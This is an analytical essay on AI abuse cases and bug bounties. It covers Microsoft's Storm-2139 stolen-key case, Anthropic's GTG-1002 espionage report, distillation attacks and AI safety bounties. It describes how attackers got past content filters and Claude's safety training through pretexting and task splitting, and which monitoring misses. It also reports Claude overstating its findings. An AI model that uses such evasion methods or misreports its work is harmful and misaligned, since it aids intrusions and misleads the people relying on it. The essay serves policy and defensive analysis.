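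Prize contests and bug bounties now pay people to show how planted text can hijack an AI agent. A hijacking usually leaves evidence, such as a message the user never meant to send, but planted text that makes a review slightly kinder or gets a supplier mentioned first leaves no such evidence. Reviewers and buyers can protect themselves only by doing the work they had hoped to give the AI, which is checking the paper or comparing the suppliers.

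## Storm-2139 and GTG-1002: probing for crime and espionage

A company that runs an AI model can usually see which account sent a request, what the model replied and how often similar requests arrive. Companies search these records for criminals and spies, and two of the cases they have made public are unusually detailed. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly ran AI models on stolen credentials and used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses the name GTG-1002 for a group it believes was spying for the Chinese state.

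Almost everything known about each group comes from the company whose service it used. Microsoft's claims are allegations in a lawsuit, and Anthropic has released little of its evidence.

### How someone else pays for the model

A program that uses a rented model often identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that it sends with every request. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, where keys are 52 random characters, too long to guess. But anyone who gets a copy of a key can use the service at the owner's expense. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* therefore calls the scheme LLMjacking.

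According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate content it prohibits. Its investigators concluded that the keys were stolen, some from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft alleges that the thieves used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

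Microsoft has given differing accounts of where the keys came from. In the complaint, it says it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of them. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post from the same day, it says members collected exposed credentials from public sources. Both statements could be true if public sources supplied only some of the keys. The source matters to customers because a firm can avoid leaving keys in published code by being more careful, but preventing break-ins to its systems is harder.

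### Tool makers, resellers and users

Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote software that let people with little technical skill generate images with stolen keys. The software also showed when Microsoft's filters had refused a request, which allegedly helped the group work out how to get around them. Providers adapted the software and supplied it to users, who wrote the requests. They often offered different levels of service at different prices.

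In terms of the incentive test, the creators took on a large *c* once so that everyone else's could be small. Users didn't need their own stolen keys or any understanding of how the software worked. Publishing a jailbreak also lowers *c* for its readers, but here the suppliers charged users.

Users paid the providers, but the owners of the stolen keys bore the main cost of the service. Microsoft alleges that the group knew it was draining the balances of paying customers. If a provider charged 100 users $10 a month each, and each user generated $30 worth of images a month, the provider would collect $1,000 and the victims would lose $3,000. The provider would keep nearly all of the $1,000, whereas an honest reseller charging the same price would lose $2,000 a month.

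Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the network earned. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to claim that one of the group's relay servers had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions from Azure. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft suspects that some such emails came from members trying to blame one another. In court, Microsoft alleged only that its own costs were well over $5,000, the threshold for its main computer-fraud claim.

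The users had different motives. Microsoft accuses four of them, whom it knows only by online aliases, of making abusive images of celebrities. Three others, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly got in but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may simply have wanted cheap access to a good model, like the shoppers who got free answers from Amazon's Rufus.

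### The lawsuit

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, and believes the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024. On December 19 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services* (2025) notes that the complaint stayed under seal until mid-January. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that by then a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the company called instrumental to the scheme.

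The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit for jailbreaking, but Microsoft's case under that law is much more conventional. Only customers who identify themselves can use Microsoft's service, and the defendants allegedly got in using other people's keys.

Microsoft also relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. It argues that the software behind its service, including the software that filters requests, is such a work. It makes two claims under this law, one for breaking the locks and one for supplying the tools. For each, it says it could choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for every violation instead of proving its losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations per claim, which gives a range of

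2,500 × $200 = $500,000 to 2,500 × $2,500 = $6.25 million

Under the copyright argument, a hobbyist who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary paid account might also be liable, despite having stolen nothing, if bypassing a content filter counts as breaking a digital lock. A court could rule for Microsoft without deciding whether it does, because the group had allegedly got past the key system before reaching the filter.

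Within weeks of the seizure, members of the group were speculating online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some turned on each other. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft (2025) says in its annual Digital Defense Report that some users went silent and that informants came forward with the names of key figures. The suit raised *q* even for people Microsoft had not yet found, because their associates now had a reason to give them up.

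On February 27, 2025, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint and named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft called them the primary developers of the tools in its blog post, but its diagram of the network shows three of the four as providers. The distinction would matter at a trial, because writing a tool, adapting it and selling access to it each need different proof.

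Microsoft said it had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida, whom it did not name in case prosecutors wanted to pursue them. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect for the time being. In March 2025 it sent criminal referrals to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol.

Microsoft has not announced an arrest or a judgment since. Its list of cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, runs to June 2026, and the entry on Storm-2139 ends with the seizures. Other entries include arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt, so Microsoft does publicise such outcomes. There could still be a sealed case or one Microsoft has chosen not to mention, but the claims against the four named people remain allegations.

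### What a civil suit can do to people abroad

The suit was useful because the network depended on American companies, which a court can give orders to wherever the defendants live. The network allegedly used a server rented from Amazon, connections through the internet company Cloudflare, and web addresses managed by two registries in Reston, Virginia. The court had less power over the defendants themselves, since a civil court in Virginia can't imprison anyone and a defendant in Iran can probably ignore an order to pay damages.

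Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023) explain the strategy in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*. Hogan-Burney was then a manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and Ramsey is a lawyer who litigates such cases. The company first asks for an injunction, a court order that takes websites or servers out of the defendants' control. American firms that host such sites have long required a court order before they act. The company then gets permission for discovery, which lets it try to identify the defendants by demanding records from the firms they used. If the defendants are told about the case and never appear, the court can enter a default judgment against them.

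Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti criticised this strategy in 2021. They argued that judges lack the expertise to check a company's technical requests when no defendant is present to object, that the court orders can harm third parties, and that governments should build international institutions to do this work. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that judges question witnesses, that defendants can join the case at any time, and that victims can't wait years for a treaty. They concede that one early operation caused a brief outage for people uninvolved in the crime.

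Their reply is convincing when a court seizes a website that exists to sell stolen access, because the court can return the website if it made a mistake. It is less convincing when a company publishes someone's name, because a person Microsoft misidentified could find it hard to pay for an American lawyer and harder to undo the publicity.

Defendants who do appear may use the case to gather information about the company suing them. Google sued people in Russia whom it accused of running Glupteba, a network of hijacked computers, and named them to make it harder for them to work in secret. In *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, Google says the defendants fought the case partly to learn about Google's defences. The court penalised them for trying to mislead it and entered a default judgment against them.

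Microsoft calls the reaction to its Storm-2139 suit proof of a powerful deterrent. The arguments and accusations show that members were frightened, but users who went silent may have either given up or found another supplier and a more private place to talk. Microsoft warned in the complaint that the group would probably resume if it got more stolen keys.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic described GTG-1002 in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It concluded that the users were trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

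The operators chose the targets, then allegedly had Claude look for weaknesses in the targets' systems, break in and sort through what it found. To get past the model's safety training, they pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The pretence was plausible because real security firms do ask models for this kind of help.

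By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. If *s* is the share of the labour that a model takes over, and people's time is the only limit, the same team can run

1/(1 − *s*)

times as many operations. That is five times as many at 80 percent and ten times as many at 90 percent, so the range hides a big difference. The formula also assumes that *s* measures hours of human labour. If it measures the number of actions, the gain could be much smaller, since a model may take thousands of trivial actions while a person spends a day on one hard choice.

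Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations as it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Nobody has announced a lawsuit or named any of the operators. A suit would probably achieve little against people who work for their own government, and *L* for them may be only the trouble of opening a new account. *V* is also hard to reduce, because nobody can take back a document that a spy has already read.

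### Whether to believe the 90 percent

Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's report as soon as it appeared. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without evidence others could verify. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or files that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Dan Tentler, the founder of another security firm, found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else.

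Anthropic also had to correct the figure in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still far faster than a person could type, but the error suggests the company published in a hurry.

Anthropic had some reason to withhold details that might identify victims or show the attackers how they were caught. The group relied largely on common, freely available tools, so there may have been few distinctive files to list. Neither point explains why Anthropic couldn't say how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure.

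The basic claim, that someone misused Claude to attack about 30 organisations, is fairly credible, because it is embarrassing for a company to announce and the organisations Anthropic notified could have contradicted it. The claim about autonomy deserves more caution, because it makes the product look powerful and Anthropic used the report to argue that defenders need AI too. Tentler's objection has become weaker as models have improved. On the web page for its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says that AI now lets attackers work with greater speed, scale and autonomy. That makes a campaign like this one more plausible, but it is not evidence about what happened in September 2025.

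There is even less public evidence for the attribution to China. Anthropic may have good grounds for it, such as payment records or overlaps with earlier attacks, but outsiders can only judge the claim by how much they trust the company.

### How monitoring finds people like this

Microsoft's complaint describes in unusual detail how the company monitors for abuse. Software first scores users' prompts and the model's outputs for signs of hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Other software then looks for patterns over time, such as how often a customer's requests are harmful and how severe they are. If both raise concern, an authorised employee may read the flagged exchanges and confirm or correct the software's assessment. Microsoft then emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

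A company needs the human step because abuse is rare. In an invented example, a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to criminals or spies. Its software flags 90 percent of the bad accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the good ones. It therefore flags 900 bad accounts and 9,999 good ones, and the chance that a flagged account is bad is

900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8 percent

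A company that banned every flagged account would ban about 11 honest customers for each offender, and some of those customers would be researchers testing in good faith. Investigators reduce this number by looking at evidence the software did not use. They might check whether a customer that claims to be a security firm has a website, or whether its supposed clients agreed to a test.

GTG-1002 shows why patterns can reveal more than individual requests. Each small task was meant to look like ordinary security work, but together the tasks targeted some 30 unrelated organisations in different industries, at a speed no human could match. A filter that checks one request at a time would miss this pattern.

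Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish the victim and leave the thief free to use another stolen key, so Microsoft replaced the keys instead. Microsoft also recommends that customers change their keys regularly and set up alerts for unusual activity. A sudden jump in the bill may be the first sign of theft a customer sees, and the customer can judge better than Microsoft whether its own staff caused it.

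In an espionage case, the people who most need a warning may have no relationship with the AI company. A chemical manufacturer that isn't an Anthropic customer can't see Claude's logs, and its own security staff may have missed the intrusion. Notifying such victims is probably the most useful thing an AI company can do after it stops an attack, because banning attackers from the model doesn't remove them from a victim's network.

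Published threat reports also warn organisations that the company didn't know were at risk, and they show that attackers' motives are mixed. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes both states and criminal groups building AI into their attacks to pursue the same objectives as before. Microsoft lists the theft of AI serving capacity as one way attackers now target AI systems, so the kind of theft behind Storm-2139 was still a concern two years later.

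### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some large-scale abuse involves no forbidden content. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but a rival who collects the answers without permission can save much of the cost of the original research. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude this way.

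In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667

exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The individual questions may also have been perfectly innocent, such as a request to solve a maths problem and explain the reasoning. Neither a content filter nor a simple cap on messages would reliably catch this. Anthropic says it looked instead for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

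Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it published too little for outsiders to check who was behind the accounts. Its figures also don't show how much the copying helped. Sixteen million answers could greatly improve a rival model or add little to what its developer already had, depending on how good the questions were.

The harm falls mainly on Anthropic, which loses part of the advantage it paid for. Anthropic argues that the public could suffer too, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but any capable model with weak safeguards would pose the same risk, however it was trained.

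### Why bans don't last

A ban removes an account, and the person behind it can often get another. Suppose a new account costs *a*, each day's use is worth *v*, and the company takes *t* days to notice and ban it. Coming back pays as long as

*vt* > *a*

If an account costs $10 and a day's use is worth $20, the company has to ban it within 12 hours to make returning unprofitable. If the ban takes three days, the user gains $50 per account. For a spy, a day's use may be worth so much that the company can't realistically ban accounts fast enough.

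Companies can also try to raise *a*. Microsoft pursued a Vietnam-based group, which it calls Storm-1152, that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's websites and improving detection cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. Going after a wholesaler makes accounts scarcer for every buyer, including those the company has never identified. Identity checks also raise *a*, but they inconvenience honest users and wouldn't have stopped people using a real customer's key.

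### What the published cases leave out

Companies can report only the abuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how much abuse there is. If 100 groups misuse a service one year and the company catches 20 percent of them, it can report 20 cases. If only 80 groups misuse it the next year but the company catches half because its monitoring has improved, it can report 40 cases, even though abuse has fallen.

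The groups that get caught may also be unusual. Storm-2139 made images that Microsoft's filters were designed to detect, and GTG-1002 sent requests at a conspicuous rate. A patient spy who asks a few careful questions a day might never trigger an alert. An AI company also can't monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers, and anyone who fears a ban has a reason to do that.

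Better detection usually means keeping more of what people type. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service normally stores requests and replies for up to 30 days. To read them, Microsoft employees must use special workstations and get a manager's approval, and they can open only exchanges that the software has flagged. For customers in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there. These limits protect the great majority of customers, who have done nothing wrong, but they also mean that nobody reviews an exchange the software fails to flag.

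Some customers, such as those who handle legally protected data, can't accept even this. Microsoft lets approved customers turn the storage off if it considers the risk of misuse low. That is reasonable for a hospital, for example, whose patients never agreed to let a software company read their records. But if someone steals the hospital's key, investigators will have no stored requests showing how the thief used it.

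## OpenAI's bug bounties from 2023 to 2026

A bug bounty gives people who find a flaw a reason to report it before anyone misuses it, while monitoring and bans deal with people who are already misusing a model. OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023 and has since changed what it pays for, and how much, several times.

Before that, people who found a flaw had to rely on the company's goodwill. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher recalls reporting in early 2023 that an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT without the user clicking anything. He could only correspond by email, and he found that OpenAI had little interest in fixing the problem. He also reported the same flaw in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which applied a general fix that May.

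### Why jailbreaks didn't count as bugs

The 2023 bounty paid from $200 for minor security flaws to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. OpenAI ran it through Bugcrowd, which handles reports and payments for other companies' bounties.

The rules excluded jailbreaks, as well as getting the model to say bad things, write malicious code or pretend to reveal secrets. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form and did not pay for these reports.

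A later case shows what OpenAI meant by a discrete bug. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter found that an attacker could use a shared ChatGPT link to access all the private chats of anyone who opened it, and to act from their account. The flaw was in an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, which accepted messages from other windows without properly checking where they came from. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter reported the flaw on October 18, OpenAI had blocked the attack by October 26, and Parameter published its account two days later. The keyboard's makers then changed its default settings to reject messages from elsewhere.

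Engineers can correct a fault like this in the code and then check that the attack no longer works. They can't fix a jailbreak this way because it doesn't come from a faulty line of code. A developer can block one wording, but another may still work, as Pliny the Prompter claimed of his own jailbreaks. Retraining or adding a filter takes longer and may make the model refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI had a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak. In 2023 almost anyone could write one, so if 10,000 people had sent in variations on the same trick, paying each the $200 minimum would have cost $2 million. The case for paying nothing at all was weaker, because OpenAI wanted the reports and said they helped it improve the model. But hobbyists were already posting plenty of jailbreaks for free.

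### How the top award rose

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced an increase in the company's top bug bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. By then OpenAI had more than 400 million weekly users, so a serious flaw could expose far more people than in 2023. The increase applied only to "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", and OpenAI still paid much less for ordinary critical flaws.

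OpenAI raised those lower awards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a base award of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT. Exceptional critical flaws can still earn a base award of up to $100,000. Across medium, high and critical flaws, the midpoint of the award range more than quadrupled on average.

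Three bonuses multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives two of the multipliers as 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third depends on the researcher's loyalty tier. OpenAI's example of a maximum payout is $171,925, so the multiplier for the highest tier must be

171,925 / (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15

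The same three multipliers raise the $30,000 base to about $51,577. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI gives this figure for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, which previously earned $6,500. A newcomer who submitted an excellent report on an older feature would get only the quality bonus, for a total of $34,500. Both large figures are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

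Parameter got $5,000 for reporting its flaw, which the blogger Simon Willison thought might be low. A few days after Parameter published, OpenAI announced the new award ranges and promised to top up any award from the previous 30 days that would have been larger under them. Parameter had reported its flaw 15 days before the announcement, so its award should qualify.

OpenAI announced a wider security effort at the same time. TechRadar took the title of its article, *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, from OpenAI's explanation for the effort. As part of the effort, researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

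### What finders usually get

Most awards have been a tiny fraction of the advertised maximum. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that on the bounty's first day the largest award was $6,500 and most were between $200 and $300. Later figures come from eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

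| When | Bounty | Awards so far | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, April 2023 | Security | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| March 2025 | Security | 209 | Not given |
| Shortly after the safety bounty opened in March 2026 | Security | 417 | $590.95 over three months |
| The same time | Safety | 2 | $500 |
| Later in 2026 | Safety | 6 | $250 over three months |

OpenAI paid for about as many security flaws in the year after March 2025 as in the two years before, so the yearly rate roughly doubled. The higher top award may have led more people to look, but OpenAI also had more products to search. At $590.95 each, all 417 awards would have cost about $246,000, though this estimate is rough because a single exceptional award could add $100,000.

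The safety bounty's six awards are harder to interpret. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that OpenAI's systems may already be robust, that too few people know about the bounty, or that the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money. The author thinks the first is most likely. We can't tell without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected some of them, which the author complains that OpenAI keeps private. If it received sixty reports, for example, six awards would suggest strict judging or poor reports, but if it received only seven, they would suggest that hardly anyone was looking.

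### What the safety bounty pays for

The Safety Bug Bounty opened to the public in March 2026, with a top award of $7,500. It accepts reports of problems that could cause real harm but aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

The main category is indirect prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. OpenAI also pays for ways to make its agents take forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website.

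Another category is proprietary information, including details of how a model reasons. Such details could help a rival copy the model. The bounty also covers ways to evade account controls, such as bans and checks against automated sign-ups.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists further conditions. The problem must be in the design or implementation of a current product, an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to fix or reduce it. OpenAI says it requires these steps because the programme rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". Researchers may attack only their own test accounts.

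Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples include making a model use rude language or return information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

Nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection either, but it can still meet the requirement for a fix because engineers can often limit what a hijacked agent does. For instance, they can make it ask before sending an email or stop it from opening unfamiliar addresses. Software can't so easily limit the harm from a dangerous answer, because the user already has the answer.

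### The 50 percent rule

A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI has reason to want reliable attacks because its staff have to reproduce the problem and later confirm that a fix worked. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a dozen failures after a fix are almost no evidence that the fix worked.

That reason supports some minimum, but 50 percent is higher than it requires. If an attack works with probability *s* and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row without any fix is

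(1 − *s*)*ⁿ*

An attack that works 40 percent of the time would fail ten times in a row by chance only 0.6 percent of the time, so after ten failures the engineers could be fairly confident that their fix had worked. An attack that works 5 percent of the time would have to fail 90 times in a row to bring that chance below 1 percent, which is still feasible if software runs the tests.

Whether an attack appears to meet the rule also depends on how many times someone tests it. A hijack with a true success rate of 60 percent has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten tries, and so appearing to fail. One with a true success rate of 40 percent has about a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least five times, and so appearing to pass. A researcher whose attack is close to the threshold should therefore run many more than ten tests.

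The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the threshold far too high because some exploits can do great damage even if they work only once. But it quotes a more flexible rule from the bounty's terms, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still high impact and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke. A researcher whose hijack works 40 percent of the time might therefore still receive an award.

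### A private prize for biology

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its GPT-5.5 model to answer all five questions in a biological safety test. Participants had to apply, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The prize covered only the model running in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and testing was to last about three months.

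In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until July 27; after that, only GPT-5.6 counted. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial success. The announcement doesn't say whether anyone had won the original prize.

A universal jailbreak is no easier to fix than one that makes a model swear, but it could do more harm, since a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. OpenAI can also use the prize to learn how well its safeguards withstand skilled attackers, which is worth knowing before a fix exists. If nobody wins after a serious effort, OpenAI still gets useful information without paying the prize.

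### Four finders and what they can expect

The incentive test shows how these rules affect different people. For someone who already has a working attack, the expected payment for reporting it is *rB*, where *r* is the chance that the report is accepted and *B* is the award. The chances of payment below for the two hijacks and the biology prize are invented, while the chance for rude language is zero under the rules. The $500 award is the average of the safety bounty's first two awards.

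| Finder | Chance of payment | Award | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a hijack that works 60 percent of the time | 50% | $500 | $250 |
| Has a hijack that works 40 percent of the time | 5% | $500 | $25 |
| Has a jailbreak that produces rude language | 0% | None | $0 |
| Tries for the biology prize | 5% | $25,000 | $1,250 |

Suppose each of the first three finders values the attention from immediately posting their attack online at $100. The finder with the 60 percent hijack does better by reporting it, while the other two do better by posting. Publicity is the only reward available for the rude jailbreak, and a post about a rude reply does little harm.

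The attack that works 40 percent of the time is a more serious problem. If 1,000 people's agents read the planted text, the attack would hijack about 400 of them, compared with 600 for the more reliable attack. It does two-thirds as much harm, but the expected payment for reporting it is only a tenth as much. If someone posts the attack for attention, those 400 people would be harmed.

OpenAI could make reporting pay better than posting by raising the award or by accepting more of the less reliable hijacks. At a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the award would have to exceed $2,000. At a 25 percent chance, the existing $500 award would be enough, with an expected payment of $125.

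Someone trying for the biology prize hasn't found anything yet, so the time spent still matters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, or about 16 hours each. At $50 an hour, a rate made up for illustration, 16 hours would cost $800. A 5 percent chance of winning $25,000 is worth $1,250, so the expected gain is $450 after subtracting the cost of the time. With the July prize of $50,000, the expected gain rises to $1,700.

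Five percent is probably too optimistic for most applicants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 in a challenge with 339 researchers. If each team were one person, about 1 percent of participants succeeded. At those odds, even the $50,000 prize would be worth only $500 on average, less than the applicant's time is worth. The non-disclosure agreement also prevents a winner from showing off the jailbreak, so applicants need some other reason to take part, such as enjoyment, concern about biological weapons or unusual skill.

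### What other companies buy

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks more readily than OpenAI. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safety system it hadn't yet released. In May 2025 the maximum was $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. An Effective Altruism Forum post gives a later maximum of $35,000 and says that participants must have relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

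These bounties test Anthropic's classifiers, separate filters that check users' messages and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists other aims, including testing whether its monitoring detects attacks and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. A company can pursue both without being able to fix each jailbreak individually.

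In July 2026 Anthropic also opened a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) describes how the company grades them. Anthropic considers how hard the technique is to discover, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and whether it works for one request, one type of request or almost anything. This partly answers OpenAI's objection that jailbreaks don't fit a bounty, because Anthropic can judge how dangerous a jailbreak is and set the reward accordingly, even though it can't fix one by changing a line of code.

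Google's AI bounty is closer to OpenAI's safety bounty. It pays up to $20,000 and covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of private data, convincing phishing attacks and theft of a model. Like OpenAI, Google doesn't pay just for getting forbidden text out of a model. It pays more for flaws in its most important products, so a problem in Google Search earns more than the same problem in its research assistant NotebookLM.

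| Bounty | Main scope | Top award | Pays for jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Conventional software flaws | $100,000 before bonuses | No |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evaded account controls | $7,500 | No |
| OpenAI biology | Answers to a biological safety test | $50,000 | Yes, if universal |
| Anthropic model safety | Getting past its classifiers | $35,000 | Yes, if universal |
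| Google AI | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | No |

The awards aren't directly comparable, because finding a universal jailbreak may take a team weeks, while someone might find a data leak by accident. Even so, OpenAI's top award for hijacking one of its agents is low. Google's maximum for a list of attacks that includes similar ones is nearly three times as high, and a hijacked agent with access to someone's email could do as much damage as many conventional security flaws.

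Quinn reports that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI and to other people's open-source code that affects its cloud services. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks and prompt injections that affect other companies' models, so someone whom a developer's own rules exclude may still be able to sell a flaw legitimately. Prize contests offer another legitimate way to get paid.

### Reports written by AI

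AI tools have made real flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the company's most capable hacking model. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That count comes from a survey of some of these organisations, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher.

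The same tools can produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. In January 2026, curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty after receiving a growing number of unreliable reports, many written with AI. An open-source project may have only a few people to read reports, who must investigate a report before they can tell it is false.

For example, suppose a project receives 50 reports a week, ten of them real, and each takes two hours to check. The staff spend ten hours per real flaw. If AI raises the total to 500 reports a week but only 15 are real, they spend about 67 hours per real flaw. The project finds more flaws, but it needs about 25 full-time people to check the reports.

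Higher awards can encourage more false reports. If a false report costs 10 cents to generate and a company has a one in 100,000 chance of mistakenly paying $30,000 for it, the expected payment is 30 cents, so sending thousands is profitable. At the old award of $6,500, the expected payment was 6.5 cents, so the same scheme would have lost money. Charging people to submit reports would deter this but might also deter honest researchers. A company could instead limit how many reports a newcomer can send.

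OpenAI's quality bonus pays 15 percent more for a report with a reliable demonstration, which helps engineers isolate the problem and show how much harm it could do. The loyalty tiers favour repeat contributors. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly present the new rules as a response to AI-written reports. The rules reward honest researchers for making reports easier to check, but they don't make false reports more expensive to send.

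AI also lowers *r* for people who correctly report real flaws. OpenAI promises credit only to the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a change. If several people run similar models on the same product, they may well find the same flaw, and all but one could go without a reward. OpenAI also uses its models to search its own software for flaws. Waiting to write a better report therefore becomes riskier.

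### The dispute over secrecy

OpenAI's security bounty requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorises disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days. In return it offers them a safe harbor, which also covers research into model behaviour for which it pays no bounty. The biology bounty's non-disclosure agreement has a stronger justification, because anyone who saw a working jailbreak might be able to use it before OpenAI could block every version.

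Secrecy can also protect the public from mistaken reports. In May 2025 the researcher requilence (2025) thought ChatGPT had shown him someone else's data and reported it to OpenAI. He got an automatic acknowledgement but no reply from a person, even after a second email. After 47 days he published a warning. OpenAI then explained that the model had received an empty input and invented the text, and he apologised for calling it a leak. OpenAI was partly to blame, because a prompt reply in May would have prevented the false alarm.

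In the Hacker News discussion of requilence's warning, one commenter called the non-disclosure terms of bounties "murky". Another replied that the terms were standard and that anyone who disliked them could publish independently. A third recalled people who had signed such an agreement and then received nothing, or $100 instead of $5,000, but didn't know how typical this was. Publishing independently is an option for someone who doesn't need the money, but it is less useful to someone who has already signed and then disagrees with the company's decision.

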